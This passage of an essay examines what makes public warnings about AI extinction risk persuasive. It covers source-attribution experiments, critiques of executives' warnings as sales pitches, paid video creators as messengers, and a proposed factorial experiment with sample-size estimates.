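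### Changing the source

The closest randomised test of message source with published results concerns AI's electricity use, not extinction. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short text with either good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, attributed either to scientists or to a news article. The fifth read nothing.

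Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The fifth group's average rating was 8.5, and the table shows how far each text moved the average from that figure.

| Message | Attributed to scientists | Attributed to a news article |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cut energy use in buildings | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI could use as much electricity as a whole country | −28.4 | −30.4 |

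The content of the message had a large effect on people's responses, while its source had almost none. The source made a clear difference only to whether people who had read the good news wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many outcomes, this result could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a home heating experiment by Hafner, Elmes and Read, in which four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness had similar effects, but the framing of the message had a substantial effect.

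The experiment shows that a brief source label does little when the message is full of figures. It doesn't show that warmth is irrelevant to warnings about AI, or that people ignore a speaker's motives. The texts differed by only a few words, such as "a recent scientific study" and "a recent news article", and both versions relied on scientific authority because the news articles also reported researchers' findings. Neither version presented an individual speaker whose appearance, manner or financial interests readers could judge.

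*Expertise and emotion* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) varied perceived expertise more strongly. It showed 102 students in China invented social media posts criticising AI, from accounts that looked either expert or inexpert. Posts in emotional language increased anxiety about AI whether or not the account looked expert. When the critic looked like an expert, students rated AI as *more* useful and easier to use.

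That odd result suggests criticism from an expert can promote a technology. But some of the expert accounts belonged to people who recommend AI products or run AI companies, so readers may have responded to the profile rather than the criticism. Liu and colleagues didn't manipulate warmth or ask whether people believed in a coming catastrophe.

The closest design is another Chinese experiment, from April 2026. In *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026), 635 adults spent 40 seconds looking at a social media post about a risk from AI. The post came from one of six sources: scientists, AI companies, the government, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Participants rated the post's credibility and their own fear of AI.

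Zhang released the data with a description of the design but no findings. The experiment had about 106 people per source, too few to detect small differences reliably. Scientists and AI companies also differ in both perceived warmth and perceived competence, so a gap between them wouldn't show which quality caused it.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

An AI executive who warns of catastrophe is in much the same position as Dr Varga, whose employer stood to gain if the growers uprooted their trees. In September 2026, several AI researchers and executives said that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Some critics replied that such warnings are good for business.

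Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of AI catastrophe are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, also sees the warnings as promotion for an extraordinarily powerful product. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, writes that the warnings attract press coverage and impress investors. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, doubts the speakers' competence too, arguing that most of their predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable.

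The technology industry makes a similar charge. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse AI safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. This adds a motive that the sales-pitch argument lacked, since a company that calls its product deadly invites the government to restrict it, which makes little commercial sense unless the restrictions would hurt its rivals more.

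Anthropic has responded that good governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told the newspaper that advocates aren't raising the alarm to help the companies, though he said many advocates may be "too cozy" with them. In an essay that the news site Zeteo paired with Marx's, Soares argued that the threat is real.

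The charge of hype fits some speakers better than others. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) uses the term "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. Jones applies it to Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic who put the chance of AI killing everyone within about ten years at 10%, and to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic because of such fears. A wish to sell Anthropic's products is a less convincing explanation for warnings from someone who gave up a salary there, and a poor one for warnings from university scientists who don't work for an AI company.

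A motive also doesn't make a claim false. The blight in Dr Varga's valley could be real even if the fruit company would profit from the warning. Still, listeners who can't check the claim have good reason to give it less weight.

#### Distrusting the company, believing the danger

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic went public, a group of prominent people made a different accusation in *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). They say Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

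The signatories disagree about much else. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that they include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to speed up. But Soares also signed, as did the Center for AI Safety, which published the best-known warning of extinction from AI, a one-sentence statement, in 2023. The center announced that it had signed in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

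Soares and the Center for AI Safety evidently distrust Anthropic but still believe that AI could be catastrophic. Soares faults Anthropic for acting as if the warning weren't true. Seymour and Marx doubt the danger and consider the warning an exaggeration.

An accusation of hypocrisy could still make the warning less convincing to the general public. People might infer that a company that really expected disaster would behave differently, as with the climate researcher's wasteful house. Or they could conclude, as Soares does, that the company needs restraining. Nobody appears to have tested how either accusation affects people's beliefs about AI.

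### Online creators as messengers

Some campaigners have started looking for messengers outside the AI industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen makers of popular videos, some of them about novels or climate change. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

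Campaigners pay other channels to carry their warnings partly for the reach. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another channel to make had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million.

Creators might also have an advantage in warmth. Their followers have chosen to watch them, often for years, and they don't sell AI. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, has an audience that is about 70% women, much of it in the African diaspora, and says these viewers might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community. But most creators aren't experts on AI, so they depend on the researchers they quote to seem competent. Sponsorship also gives them a financial motive, which is what critics hold against the executives.

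A paid messenger may not agree with the sponsor. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he takes all the views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers might trust him more for admitting this, but it does little to strengthen the warning.

View counts don't measure whether viewers changed their minds, and drama inflates them. A video by Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, flopped when its title mentioned blackmail, then reached 10 million views after he changed the word to "murder". Zhang's data could provide a first comparison, because influencers were one of the six sources, but those influencers specialise in science.

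### Why a warning might fail

Someone who hears an AI executive warn of human extinction may do nothing because they distrust the executive's motives. They may also find the claim implausible whoever makes it, or accept it but feel it has little to do with their own life.

In a 2025 Seismic Foundation survey in five countries, 42% of people thought that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought that they do. But the foundation's message test suggests that distrust isn't the whole explanation. Extinction came last even though the researchers hadn't attributed it to a less trusted speaker than the other themes. Distrust could explain that result only if people associate any message about extinction with technology executives.

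More of the evidence fits the explanation that people find catastrophe implausible. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought catastrophe less likely than other harms, and Engagious concluded that a real incident made warnings of future dangers seem less like fearmongering. AI researchers also disagree about what is most worrying. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named a threat to humanity's survival, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation.

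The 97% of researchers who worry more about other things than extinction may still take extinction seriously. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, which is high for something so terrible. AI has also advanced a great deal since both surveys. But a listener who hears mainly the 97% figure may well decide that the danger is far-fetched.

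In the Bryson Gillette survey, 66% of Americans called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Respondents could say this without thinking extinction likely, just as people wear seat belts without expecting a crash.

Trippenbach and colleagues prefer explanations based on remoteness. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own experience. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these ideas directly on warnings about AI. Their results raise a problem for the idea that people avoid thinking about death, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also involve death on a huge scale, did better than messages about extinction. Familiarity may explain the difference, since people know that such weapons exist and have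 killed.

These explanations can all be partly true. A listener who finds a claim far-fetched may wonder why anyone would make it, and so come to distrust the speaker. A survey taken afterwards couldn't show whether the disbelief or the distrust came first.

### An experiment that could separate them

To separate the effects of the speaker and the message, researchers would need to vary them independently. Participants could all read a short profile of the same invented AI researcher, then a warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A computer would randomly choose the version of each part that a participant reads.

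| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Honesty | The researcher once reported their own error and lost a prize, or hid the same error until a colleague exposed it |
| Friendliness | Colleagues describe the researcher as good company, or as distant |
| Competence | The researcher's past forecasts about AI were mostly right, or mostly wrong |
| Message | The argument alone, the argument with a real incident, or the argument with what a catastrophe would mean for the reader's own town |

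This gives 24 combinations (2 × 2 × 2 × 3). Another group would read nothing, to show how much the warning changes beliefs.

The sign of honesty should be unrelated to AI. Resigning from an AI company in protest, though a more natural example, is also evidence that an insider thinks the danger is real, so it could make readers more worried without making the researcher seem any more honest. For the same reason, the error has to be identical in both versions, so that only the researcher's response to it differs.

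A separate group should read the profiles without the warning and rate the researcher's honesty, friendliness and competence. This would show whether each change to a profile affects only the intended quality. It would also rule out the reverse causation that may have affected the climate experiments.

The main outcomes would be people's estimate of the chance of extinction, from 0 to 100, their support for specific policies, and something that costs them a little, such as giving part of their payment to a campaign. The explanations predict different results:

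- If distrusted motives are the problem, the honest researcher should be more persuasive with every version of the message.
- If the claim seems implausible, the incident should raise the estimate even when the researcher seems dishonest.
- If the harm seems remote, the passage about the reader's town should increase support and donations more than it changes the estimate.

Honesty might also matter less once researchers can point to an incident, because readers would no longer have to take their word for everything. Engagious's results weakly suggest this but can't establish it.

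Such an experiment would have to be large. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points and the honest researcher raises the average by 3, about 3,100 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing honesty, friendliness and competence together requires no more people than testing one of them, because every participant counts towards all three comparisons. Detecting that honesty matters 3 points more with one message than with another would take four times as many people, or about 12,500 for two messages and 19,000 for all three messages. That is still smaller than the planned megastudy on climate scientists.

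An invented researcher has no reputation, so a second experiment should use real types of messenger. It could attribute the same warning to the head of an AI company, an engineer there, a former employee, a university researcher or a popular video creator. It should test the executive and the engineer separately, because Bryson Gillette combined them in one answer. Half the participants would also read the accusation that AI companies profit from such warnings. If the accusation weakens the executive's warning much more than the university researcher's, listeners are judging motives. If it weakens both equally, it has probably made the danger seem less real.
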